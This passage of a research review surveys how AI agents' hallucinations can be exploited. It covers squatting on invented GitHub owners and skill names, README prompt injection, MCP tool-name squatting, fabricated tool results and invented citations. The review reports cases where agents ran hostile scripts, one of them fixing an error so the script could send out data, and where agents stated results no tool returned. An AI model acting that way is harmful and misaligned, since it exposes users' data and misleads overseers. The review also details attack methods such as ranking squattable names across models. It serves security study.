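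The rates were lower in everyday use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Using a similar test, they classified 0.3% to 2% of the links the chatbots cited from search results as hallucinated. Both studies counted whole URLs, including invented pages on real sites. If the proportions were similar to those in Unit 42's study, only about a tenth of the hallucinated links would lead to a domain an attacker could register.

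Search can also lead users to phishing pages that already exist. When Netcraft asked the AI search engine Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link was a fake built with Google's free website service. The attacker did not need to predict an invented address or register a domain.

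## Invented repositories and skills that agents fetch

When a chatbot invents a web address, the user still has to open it, but an agent may download what is there, read it and act on it by itself. One wrong name can therefore let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Two papers from July 2026 measured parts of this attack. Spira and colleagues tested what happens when a user asks for a project or skill by name, and Yuan and colleagues studied agents that recommend skills.

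### From a missing owner to an attacker's command

When a user tells a coding agent to clone a GitHub project (download a copy of its repository) and gives only the project's name, the model has to supply the owner's account name in its tool call. If it gives an account name that nobody has registered, the download fails. But an attacker can register that account and put a repository with the right name there. The download then succeeds, and the integration layer returns the result to the model just as it would for the real project.

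The agent then has to find out what it has downloaded. Most repositories include a README, which describes the project and explains how to run it, and some include rules for AI coding tools. When the agent opens these files, their text enters the model's context, which is all the text the model takes into account when it writes its next output. The context also holds the user's request and the application's instructions. Models can't reliably tell which text to obey and which only to read, so an attacker can hide a prompt injection in the README. A model that follows the injected instructions writes another tool call, perhaps to run a script from the repository, and the integration layer carries it out with whatever access the user has given the agent.

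### Why an agent's mistake can do more harm than bad advice

A person who gets a wrong address from a chatbot may notice that the owner's name looks odd, that the account is a few days old, or that the README requires something no such program should need. An agent could catch these signs too, but in the tests by Spira and colleagues, no coding assistant refused to run the attack because of its content, even when the injected text openly addressed AI agents. In one run, an agent fixed an error in the hostile script and kept running it until the script had sent out the data.

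The attacker also gains the agent's abilities. Many agents can read files, run programs and send data over the internet, so the attacker doesn't have to find a flaw in the user's other software. A squatted skill can do lasting harm because it stays installed and the agent may read it again for later tasks. The user may not notice anything wrong, since a malicious skill can still do the job it advertises. *PhantomSkill* (2026), which studies malicious skills, counts an attack as successful only if the skill also does that job.

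Restricting an agent's access limits the damage. The developers of NanoClaw, one of the personal assistants tested, told the researchers that NanoClaw runs agents in a container, an isolated environment, and that the attack did not escape it. But they also assume that anyone who gains access to an agent can take all the data the agent can reach.

### Wrong owners for recent projects

Spira and colleagues tested how often models guess the wrong owner, using ten projects created in 2025 that were trending on GitHub and five famous ones created between 2013 and 2018. They gave six models each project's name, without any agent software, and asked for the command to clone it. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.1 and 5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Each model answered 100 times per project, for a total of 9,000 queries.

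The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of queries about recent projects and 0.9% of those about old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a recent project with a model, the model never named the right owner. The exceptions mostly involved a few projects that had appeared before the model's training data ended, which suggests the errors come from missing knowledge rather than a general tendency to get addresses wrong.

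But most wrong answers were useless to an attacker. Depending on the model, 34% to 64% of the answers named a real but unrelated account, which an outsider can't register. Claude Opus 4.5 often named Anthropic, its developer, as the owner. It did so in all 100 answers about one project and 96 of those about another, though Anthropic owned neither. Some answers contained only a placeholder for the owner, such as "username".

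In 27% of the queries about recent projects (1,602 of 6,000), the models named a nonexistent account that anyone could register. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58% depending on the project. The 27% is a better measure of what an attacker could exploit than the 92.4%, which also includes errors that lead nowhere or to somebody else's account.

The most predictable error, which all six models made, was to use the project's name as the owner's name too. It made up 46% to 47% of answers from the GPT models, 15% to 38% from Gemini and 10% to 16% from Claude. Spira and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore register an account named after every new project on GitHub's trending list without querying a model. This would not always work, because for one of the ten projects, the error was the most common answer overall but somebody already owned the account.

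### Finding a target that several models share

An attacker doesn't know which model a victim uses, and a name that one model repeats constantly may never come from another. The same project could draw one owner from a model in more than 90% of runs and up to 91 different answers from another model. Spira and colleagues therefore rank names by their average frequency across models. If *p*₁(*c*) is the share of the first model's answers that gave the name *c*, and there are *m* models, the score is:

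*S*(*c*) = [*p*₁(*c*) + *p*₂(*c*) + … + *p*ₘ(*c*)] / *m*

Each model has equal weight, however many usable answers it produced. The attacker registers the highest-ranked name that is still available.

The researchers also applied this method to a sixteenth project, which makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. The most common answer gave the project's name as the owner's name too. It accounted for 76% to 87% of answers from the two Gemini and two GPT models, 16% from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most 2% from Claude Opus 4.5. The average across the models was about 57%, so an attacker who registered that one name would have matched more than half of all answers, but almost none from Opus.

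The ten other recent projects were poorer targets. The top-ranked name was available to register for five of them, with scores between 23% and 35%. For three others, the top-ranked name was the real owner's, because the method ranks all answers and some models gave the correct one. Every project had at least one available name among its ten highest-ranked answers, but a name near the bottom of that list would catch few victims. Only 18 of the 1,616 distinct addresses were both available and produced by at least two models.

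The paper overstates how easily an attacker could exploit models that nearly always give the same answer. In 12 of the 60 pairings, one answer made up at least 90% of the total, and the paper concludes that a single registration would intercept most downloads in those cases. But three of those 12 answers were correct, and several others named existing accounts, including Anthropic's, which an attacker could not register.

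### How often coding assistants repeat the error

Results for a model on its own don't show how often an application built on it will download the wrong repository. Spira and colleagues asked version 0.26.0 of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to clone each recent project 50 times. The agent produced a usable address in 287 of the 500 runs, and 235 of these (82%) were wrong. Of all 500 runs, 47% gave a wrong address and 26% named an account that anyone could register. The underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had been wrong every time when the researchers questioned it directly.

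Cursor CLI, another command-line agent, let researchers change the model while keeping the application the same. In its April 2026 version, the share of wrong addresses for recent projects was 0% with Claude Opus 4.5, between 1.5% and 8% with four Gemini and GPT models, and 71.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the difference depended on whether the model searched the web before downloading.

Small changes in wording could reverse the models' ranking. When the researchers told Cursor CLI to "clone" the AirPods project, it gave a wrong address in 6% of runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 100% with Sonnet 4.5. When they asked it to print the command for cloning the project, the rates were 90% for Gemini and 20% for Sonnet. An attacker can't control how users phrase such requests, and no wording was safe with every model.

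### End-to-end tests on coding assistants

For the full attack, the researchers registered the invented account for the AirPods project and published a harmless copy of the project there. They then asked each assistant to clone the project and recorded whether it fetched their copy. To keep the attack away from other people, they added it only to the downloaded README and a script on their own test computer.

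The researchers tried two attacks. In one, a script searched the computer for files of access keys and sent them to the researchers' server. The keys were fake. In the other, injected instructions made the agent misuse its own tools, for example to send the researchers a summary of its conversation with the user. An attack counted as an end-to-end success only if the agent fetched the squatted repository and then did what the attack intended. Each row of the table covers 20 trials.

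| Application and version | Model | Attack | Fetched the copy | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor 2.4.22 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Script | 7 of 20 | 25% |
| Cursor 2.4.22 | GPT-5.2 Codex | Tool misuse | 7 of 20 | 20% |
| Cursor CLI 2.2.20 | Grok Code | Script | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI 0.24.5 | Gemini 2.5 | Script | 10 of 20 | 20% |
| Gemini CLI 0.25.0 | Gemini 2.5 | Tool misuse | 10 of 20 | 35% |
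| Windsurf 1.13.5 | SWE-1.5 | Script | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat 0.36.2 | GPT-4.1 | Script | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline 3.66.0 | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Script | 11 of 20 | 45% |

The attack worked at least some of the time on all six applications, but they did not always run the script after fetching the squatted copy. Cursor CLI fetched the copy in 17 trials and ran the script in only six, while Copilot Chat ran it every time it had the copy. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes opened the README on their own, and in those cases the original request was enough. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed a further question from the user, such as how to run the project. Cline approved Python commands by default, so the script could run without the user's confirmation.

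The percentages are imprecise because 20 trials is a small sample. A result of 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The rows also differ in model, version and attack, so they can't show which application is safest.

The target was also unusually favourable to the attacker. The name the researchers registered scored about 57%, while the best score among the ten other recent projects was 35%, so the same attack on a typical trending project would probably succeed less often.

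Application updates can also change the result. With Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI gave the wrong address for the AirPods project in 65% to 75% of runs across three wordings of the request. By April, the rate had fallen to 6% for the plain request to clone the project but had risen to 90% for the request to print the command. The end-to-end tests used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, so they don't show how often the attack would succeed with the strongest current models.

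### Skills that assistants install under the wrong name

Assistants can get a skill's name wrong even when the user gives it correctly. Spira and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own computers and use through messaging apps, along with two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. All three can install skills from ClawHub, where every skill has a display name for people and a registered name for the installer. The assistant has to convert the display name into the registered name.

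The conversion failed in two ways. Sometimes the assistant dropped a word, usually "skill". For example, the registered name of ClawHub's second most downloaded skill, which has 212,000 installations, begins with "skill". In 40 attempts with four models, OpenClaw never chose the correct name, and in 38 it chose the same shortened name, which nobody had registered. In other cases, the display name bore little relation to the registered one, and the assistant turned the display name into an installable name that did not exist.

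Part of the cause was ClawHub's installation guide, which the assistant reads before installing a skill. The guide repeats the word "skill" so often that models seem to treat it as filler. To test this, the researchers gave the guide to six chat models and asked what command an assistant should run. The models dropped the word in 48 of 60 answers. After the researchers rewrote the guide to avoid the word, that fell to 17 of 60, although Claude Opus 4.6 still dropped it every time. Instructions that a model reads during a task can therefore cause these errors, as can missing knowledge.

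Searching the catalogue doesn't always turn up the real skill. For three skills with Chinese documentation, the real skill didn't appear in ClawHub's ten best matches for an English request. The skill the researchers had published under the expected English name came first, with at least twice the score of the next result.

In 127 of 140 trials (91%) across 14 skills, OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a name that an attacker could have registered. The researchers had selected skills that fit the two error patterns, so this isn't the rate for ClawHub as a whole. But they found the first pattern while testing the most popular skills, so it affects at least some of them.

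The researchers then tested two hostile versions of the skill. One sent all messages between the user and the agent to their server, and the other let the researchers control the computer's command line. Again, they published only harmless copies and tested the hostile versions on their own machine.

| Assistant and version | Model | Fetched the skill | End-to-end: messages | End-to-end: command line |
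|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw v2026.3.23-2 | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 100% | 40% |
| OpenClaw v2026.3.23-2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenClaw v2026.3.23-2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |
| ZeroClaw 0.6.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |
| NanoClaw 1.2.52 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers calculated these success rates, which range from 40% to 100%, by multiplying the results of two tests. They measured how often each assistant fetched the skill and how often a hostile skill carried out its attack once installed, in ten trials each. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 70%. GPT-5.4 Codex, the only model that often resisted, inspected the skill's scripts before running them and sometimes refused. The attack also required the user to ask for the skill again after installation.

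ClawHub objected that registering a name isn't enough to carry out the attack, because it scans skills automatically and blocks malicious ones. The tests could not settle this because they did not include a malicious skill for ClawHub to scan. Spira and colleagues respond that other researchers have evaded such scanners with fairly simple techniques, and that another study found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. Several other companies considered the attack outside the scope of their bug bounty programmes, which reward people who report security flaws. GitHub replied that its service is meant to let people create repositories under available names.

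### Skills that agents recommend but nobody has published

Users who don't know which skill they need may ask the agent to choose one. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 15,000 prompts on 12 configurations: four standalone models and eight agents. They took 5,000 prompts from posts on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. They based the other 10,000 on descriptions of popular published skills, so each of these had a correct answer. They counted a name as invented only if they found it in neither the skill registries nor public skill files on GitHub.

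The hallucination rate here is the share of distinct recommended names that were invented. It ranged from 6.5% to 62.0%. The table shows some of the configurations, with the share of prompts for which each named no skill.

| Configuration | Invented share of distinct names | Prompts with no skill named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in OpenCode | 23.3% | 92.2% |
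| GPT-5.4-mini in OpenClaw | 25.5% | 56.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 49.4% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 34.6% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 36.7% | 56.8% |
| Ministral-3 8B in OpenCode | 62.0% | 81.8% |

Agents were not consistently better or worse than models alone. GPT-5.4-mini had a higher rate in both agents, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a lower rate in Claude Code, which recommended very little. Most configurations could search the web, but a search for a plausible capability or a familiar program returns many pages that don't show whether a skill of that name exists.

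Because each name counts only once, these rates do not give the chance that a user receives an invented name.

The totals also don't agree. The paper's results for the 12 configurations list 18,338 invented names, counting a name once for each configuration that produced it. Elsewhere, the paper reports 5,669 distinct invented names, only 410 of which came from more than one configuration. Even if all 12 configurations had produced every one of those 410, the total would be only about 10,200. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The smaller number may reflect a stricter check, in which case the published rates are too high.

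On average, the rate was 43.1% for the forum questions and 29.4% for prompts based on real skills. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker because ordinary developers wrote the questions. But the researchers searched for posts about tools and plugins as well as skills, then instructed the models to answer with skill names. Many of the questions had no suitable skill, so the right response was to abstain. The result shows how models respond when no good answer exists, but it doesn't measure how often people ask such questions about skills.

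### How often an agent repeats an invented skill

To measure persistence, Yuan and colleagues ran 500 of the prompts ten times each on seven configurations. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a skill, its most common invention for that prompt appeared 7.8 times in 10 on average. In 53% of cases, it gave the same invented name all ten times. Open models were much less consistent, and their most common invention appeared only 1.5 to 2.0 times in 10.

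Across the seven configurations, the 500 most frequent invented names accounted for 57% of all invented recommendations. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, 50 names covered 96%. The researchers chose the names and measured their coverage on the same prompts, so these figures apply to an attacker who has seen the victims' questions. Choosing the names from one set of questions and measuring their coverage on another would give a fairer estimate. The persistence result doesn't have this weakness, since it comes from repeating a single prompt.

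To test whether an agent would install such a skill, the researchers chose a name that Claude Code reliably invented for one of the prompts. They created a public GitHub repository containing a harmless skill with that name. In an isolated environment, they gave Claude Code the original prompt, and it recommended the skill. They then gave it access to GitHub and told it to install what it had recommended. The agent searched the site, found their repository and installed the skill.

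This confirmed that an attacker could turn an invented recommendation into an installed skill. The researchers gave only one demonstration, used a prompt they knew would work, and asked for the installation themselves. The skill contained no attack, so the test did not show whether Claude Code would have obeyed hostile instructions.

The newness of skills may explain much of the problem. Anthropic published the Agent Skills standard in December 2025, after the training data of most of the tested models ended. Yuan and colleagues think models therefore fall back on names from elsewhere in their training data, and 15% of the invented skill names did match real packages on PyPI or npm. Only Claude Opus 4.7 had training data that ran past the standard's release, to January 2026. Without web search, 36.7% of the distinct names it gave were invented. But its training data can have included only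 a few weeks of material about the standard, so the result doesn't show how models will do once training data covers skills as well as it covers Python packages.

### Evidence from company networks

The only evidence from outside a laboratory involves names that agents found in documentation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes a report on an Israeli startup that scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. The startup's researchers looked for llms.txt files, which describe a website for AI systems and often explain how to install the company's software. They found 120 sites whose files pointed to packages or domains that nobody had registered.

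The researchers registered a handful of these names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had contacted the server, and a few dozen more computers did so over time. The packages also reported which programs had started the installation, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes.

The llms.txt test is evidence that agents in real companies install and run unfamiliar code when text they trust contains instructions to do so. But the agents copied the names instead of inventing them, much as developers copied react-codeshift from skill to skill. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists hallucination among the possible reasons for the unclaimed names, along with human error, copying mistakes and renamed or abandoned packages, but nobody has reported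 how many of the names came from a model.

Nobody has measured criminal use of invented repositories and skills. Spira and colleagues warn that attackers could use them to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by one attacker, but they tested the attack only on their own machines. The 824 malicious skills on ClawHub show that criminals publish there, but not that any of those skills took its name from a model's mistake.

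## Invented tool calls and tool results

In the attacks on repositories and skills, the agent uses a real tool to fetch the wrong thing. Agents can also hallucinate about the tools themselves, for example by calling one that doesn't exist or reporting a result that no tool returned. Researchers have measured these failures in some detail, but mostly in tests that involved no attacker.

### Four failures and how software handles them

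Suppose an office assistant has tools for weather forecasts, a calendar and email. Before carrying out a tool call, a strict integration layer checks that the call names one of these three tools and that the inputs match the tool's schema, which defines what the tool accepts.

| Failure | Short trace | What a strict integration layer does |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool that doesn't exist | The user asks for the time in Lagos. The model calls a clock tool. | Finds no clock tool, runs nothing and returns an error |
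| Choosing an irrelevant tool | The user asks for the time in Lagos. The model calls the weather tool for Lagos. | Runs the call, because the tool exists and Lagos is a valid input |
| Inventing inputs | The user asks for a meeting with Dana but gives no time. The model calls the calendar tool with "Tuesday, 10:00". | Books the meeting, because the time has the right format |
| Reporting a result that no tool returned | The user asks whether it will rain in Lagos. The model answers that the forecast is dry, without calling a tool. | Nothing, because it receives no tool call |

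Strict checking reliably stops calls to nonexistent tools, but it catches an invented input only if the input doesn't match the schema. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes one such mismatch, in which models wrote "duration" where a calendar tool expected "duration_minutes". The wrong repository owners that Spira and colleagues measured would pass, because the addresses containing them are well formed.

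A more lenient integration layer could turn an unknown tool name into an action. If it accepts the closest match, a call to a missing tool may run a different one. If it searches a public catalogue for missing tools and installs what it finds, an attacker can supply the tool. An agent with a command line can also write any command, so a list of approved tools doesn't limit it much. An invented program name usually produces an error, but npx would look for the name on npm and offer to run whatever it found. These outcomes follow from how such software works, and the experiments on invented tool calls did not measure how often they happen.

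An invented result reaches the user unless someone checks the answer against the execution log, which records the calls the integration layer carried out. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a signed receipt for every call so that software could do this check.

### Tools that are missing or irrelevant

*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when they lack the right tool. Its benchmark, SimpleToolHalluBench, has two requests for each of 296 tools. Each request needs its tool, which the model doesn't have, so the model should say it can't help.

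In the no-tool test, the model has no tools, and in the distractor test, it has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A second model judges each response and counts it as a hallucination if the first model invented a tool or tried to use the irrelevant one.

| Model | Version | No-tool test | Distractor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34.8% | 54.7% |
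| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to call tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to reason before calling tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B had the same training data and rewards, and differed only in whether they had to write out their reasoning first. This is good evidence that the reasoning step, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the rise. Training the model on mathematics problems, without any tools, also raised both rates. The version trained to reason before calling tools scored almost as well as the standard one on tests of following instructions, so a general decline in that ability doesn't explain the rise.

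The largest effect was in a small 2024 model that the researchers trained themselves. The effect was much smaller in Qwen3, which has a built-in reasoning mode that users can switch on. In the no-tool test, reasoning raised the number of hallucinated responses from Qwen3-8B from about 12 to 16 out of 296. The distractor prompt for reasoning models also told them to think and then call functions, which discouraged them from abstaining.

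An attacker could learn little from these rates about which tool names to register. According to the paper's appendix, the no-tool requests named the missing tool, so the test measured whether a model would act as if that tool were available, rather than which name it would invent. The distractor rate combines invented tools with misuse of the irrelevant tool.

Yin and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination in the version with the highest rates. Telling it not to use any tool it hadn't been given lowered the no-tool rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. They had more success with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. In some pairs, the preferred response acknowledged that the tool was missing, while the other invented a call and its output. Other pairs rewarded the model for using a tool it did have.

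DPO cut the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the distractor rate to 71.4%, but the model's score on tool-use tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. That was still above the standard model's 0.22, though the corrected model also remained more prone to invent tools. Two methods tried on one small model are too little evidence for Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful.

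### Renamed tools and "hallucination escape"

A fix can also stop working when the tools change. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) use "hallucination escape" for cases where a fix reduces errors with the tools it was tuned on but adds enough errors with other tools to cancel the gain.

They gave each model about 1,000 requests with six versions of the tool list. One version was the original. Others changed the correct tool's name, its description, the names of its inputs, or all three. The remaining version added similar-looking tools. A correct tool was always available. They mainly counted how often a model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool.

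Just renaming the correct tool raised the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 22.7% to 50.4%. Recent, much stronger models had the same weakness. The best of the four tested, GPT-6.1 Sol with reasoning turned off, went from 3.9% to 19.6%.

Models seem to make these errors because they tend to use particular tool names for particular requests. When the researchers removed the tool list and repeated each request ten times, six open models gave their most common tool name for each request in 61% to 78% of answers on average. Errors were rare when the real tool's name matched the one the model tended to use, but otherwise rose with the strength of that tendency. For Llama 3.1 8B, the error rate rose from 18% in the fifth of requests where the tendency was weakest to 79% in the fifth where it was strongest.

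Qi and colleagues tested five published fixes on two small models. With the original tool list, the fixes lowered the error rate by 8.0 percentage points on average. Qi and colleagues report a rise of 13.5 points across the other five lists, but this is the sum of the changes, or about 2.7 points per list. Averaged over all six lists, error rates were between 0.2 and 2.0 points higher than without any fix. The fixes therefore mostly moved errors from one set of tools to another, and a company that tests a fix only with its current tools could lose the benefit when a supplier renames a tool.

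The researchers' own method, EscapeGuard, checks the model's internal activity for signs that the model's habit conflicts with the tool list. If it finds them, it strengthens the model's attention to the listed tools. This cut the average error rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 41.4% to 17.2%. EscapeGuard needs access to the model's inner workings, so customers of a closed commercial model can't add it themselves.

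### Results that no tool returned

Gurram tested 13 models, most of them now old, with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools, and compared the agents' answers with what the tools had done. Hermes 3, a small open model, reported tool results it had not obtained in 42.5% of runs, the highest rate in the study. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 38.5% of runs, and GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B in 0%. These are minimum rates, because the automatic rule that counted the cases missed about a third of those that an AI judge flagged.

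The integration layer was partly responsible, so the rates reflect both the model and the software around it. Models sometimes wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, and the software accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model obtained no tool output. One Qwen model made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its standard tool-calling interface.

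People can miss such inventions too. Three annotators judged 100 of the runs against a description of each task, without seeing the correct tool output. In eight cases, most of them accepted a plausible answer even though no tool had run.

Agents may also invent a result after a tool runs and fails, especially if the failure isn't obvious. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) made Gemini 2.5 Flash call tools that always returned unusable output. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the output didn't support or a false reason for refusing.

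With a typical business prompt, 45.3% of answers were dishonest when the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, compared with none when the tool reported an error. The 45.3% figure overstates how often the model made up a number, because it includes answers that repeated the "redacted" placeholder as if it were the value, which a user would probably notice. Across all types of failure, 14.1% of answers were dishonest. That rate fell to 0.87% when the researchers required the model to begin with a line stating whether the tool had returned a usable value.

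*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) found a similar pattern in longer tasks with real files and databases. The study ran four agents 2,100 times with deliberate faults, such as a locked database or a missing file. The share of runs that ended with a wrong answer stated as fact ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The rate was highest, at 38.3%, when a tool returned only part of the data. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

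That agent failed to detect that rows were missing, but it didn't make up the number. Comparing its answer with the execution log would not reveal the mistake, because the answer matches what the tool returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that checks answers against tool outputs. It cut the rate of such wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial data.

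The same study complicates the findings of *The Reasoning Trap*. When the researchers stopped agents from writing out their reasoning, wrong answers stated as fact rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Both results can be true because they concern different situations. Reasoning may make a model more likely to try to use a tool it doesn't have, while also giving it a chance to detect that a tool's reply looks incomplete.

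### Detecting a bad call from internal activity

Software could in principle catch a bad tool call before running it. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it writes a call. The classifier estimates whether the call is hallucinated, which here means that its tool or inputs differ from those in a reference answer. Most of the calls were for calculations, such as loan payments or body mass index.

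The classifier's best accuracy was 86.4%, with the model GPT-OSS-20B. But a detector that never flagged a call would have scored 76%, because that share of the model's calls were correct. The classifier caught only 53% of the model's hallucinated calls, and 14% of the calls it flagged were correct. For Qwen-7B, the classifier's accuracy was 74%, below the 83% it would have scored by flagging nothing.

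For GPT-OSS-20B, a simpler method did better. Running the same request three times and checking whether the calls agreed was 95% accurate and caught 79% of the hallucinated calls. Using activations is faster, since the model writes the call only once. The scores may also be too favourable, because the detailed results cover as many calls as the whole dataset, although the researchers set aside 60% of it for training.

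By coincidence, Qi and colleagues also report 86.4% accuracy for a classifier that reads activations. Their classifier detects a conflict between a model's habit and the tool list. Such a conflict makes an error more likely but isn't itself a hallucination.

### What could go wrong in practice

The best evidence concerns wrong inputs to tool calls. Gurram intercepted the first tool call of a run and replaced one input with another valid one, such as a different city or patient. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, each with one changed and one unchanged run, the change raised the share of wrong outcomes from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs in which the changed run made at least one tool call and no call failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The change turned 286 correct outcomes into wrong ones, and in 157 of those cases the agent never repeated the call with the right input.

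Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, also inserted errors into agents' work and found that most models recovered better from a wrong tool than from a wrong input value. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 completed almost as many tasks with a wrong tool call as without one, but 13 percentage points fewer with a wrong value. This is probably because the wrong tool usually returns something obviously unhelpful, whereas a wrong value, such as another patient's ID, can return a record that looks just like the right one. For GPT-4o, the drops were small in both cases, at 1.9 and 2.4 points.

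These experiments show how errors spread, but not how often models make them, because the researchers inserted the errors. The tests also ran in simulations or on benchmark tasks. A wrong input to a tool that makes payments or deletes files could do permanent damage, but that is an inference.

Studies have found that agents report results from tools that never ran, and the medical tools in Gurram's study included a check for drug interactions. An agent probably could also claim to have scanned a file for malware without running the scan, but none of these studies tested a security scan.

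The risk of false audit records is also an inference. If a company keeps an agent's own summary as its record of what happened, an invented result becomes a false entry, even though the execution log would contain no such call. Healy and colleagues say that agents that skip their tools bypass security and audit controls, but they did not test this.

Errors could also spread between agents. An agent that receives another agent's report of a clean scan may approve the file without checking the log. These experiments all used single agents, so they can't show how often that would happen.

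### Whether an attacker can cause these failures

An attacker might try to remove the tool that an agent needs. *The Reasoning Trap* shows that a missing tool can lead a model to invent one, but the researchers controlled the tool list, and an outsider normally doesn't. Anyone who could edit the list could add a malicious tool instead. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) defines an attack in which a malicious tool replies that it is no longer available, but this too requires the attacker's tool to be on the list.

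Making a tool fail is easier, since an outsider can sometimes overload an online service. But this usually produces a timeout or an error message, which models handle relatively well. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers after timeouts with their business prompt. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, 14.7% of runs with timeouts ended in a wrong answer stated as fact, but some of those may have been ordinary mistakes. The attacker also can't choose what the agent invents, so the attack would be most useful where any reassuring answer is enough, such as a false report that a file is safe. Neither study tested this.

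Attackers who control what a tool returns can do more, but they don't need the model to hallucinate, because they can supply false data or a prompt injection themselves. When Xiong and colleagues planted instructions to steal user data in tools' replies, the attack succeeded in 78% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Attackers can also use tool descriptions. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) describes one that made an agent's calls fail repeatedly. The agent got stuck retrying, and the paper doesn't report that it invented a result.

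The closest equivalent to slopsquatting would be to register a tool under a name that models invent. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. Developers publish servers that offer one or more tools, and public catalogues list these servers. Once a user connects a server, the application gives the model the names and descriptions of that server's tools.

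In *MCPSecBench* (2025), researchers added a malicious tool with almost the same name as a real one, and all three applications they tested chose the malicious tool every time. A malicious tool can also do harm without running. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports an attack in which a malicious tool's description led the model to give a legitimate email tool the attacker's address instead of the intended recipient's. In most of the applications tested, the user saw only a confirmation that the email had been sent.

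None of these experiments used a name that a model had invented. *MCP-DPT* (2026), which classifies attacks on MCP, defines squatting on tool and server names as imitating trusted names. *MCP-38* (2026), a similar catalogue, recommends that registries reserve or verify popular tool names. This would not protect a name that no real tool has used.

An attacker may be able to predict some of these names, because the models that Qi and colleagues tested often repeated the same name. Getting an agent to act on the name is harder, because an ordinary agent looks only among the tools that somebody has already connected, whereas a package installer searches a public registry. As *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) points out, an attacker's tool has to be visible to the application before the model can choose it. The attacker must therefore persuade a user to connect a malicious server, or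 find an agent that searches public catalogues and connects new tools by itself.

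## Fabricated citations, invented by models or supplied to them

An invented citation can spread further than an invented tool result, which usually misleads one user. If an author copies the citation into a paper and a journal publishes it, other people and AI systems may find the reference there and repeat it. An attacker can also fabricate a citation and put it where a model will read it. Thousands of published papers already contain invented references, but the evidence on citations supplied by attackers comes from experiments.

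### What an invented reference is made of

A full reference names a work's authors, title, journal or conference, and year, and often gives a DOI or another identifier. A model that remembers no suitable work can still fill each field with something typical of the subject. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, looked through references that their software could not confirm and found four recurring patterns:

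- The authors' surnames are common in the field, but no such group of people wrote a paper together.
- The journal or conference sounds right, but it never published a paper with that title.
- The title is close to that of a real paper, but too different to match it in a database.
- The DOI is missing, or has the right format but leads nowhere.

Each of the quick checks a reader might make can therefore give false reassurance:

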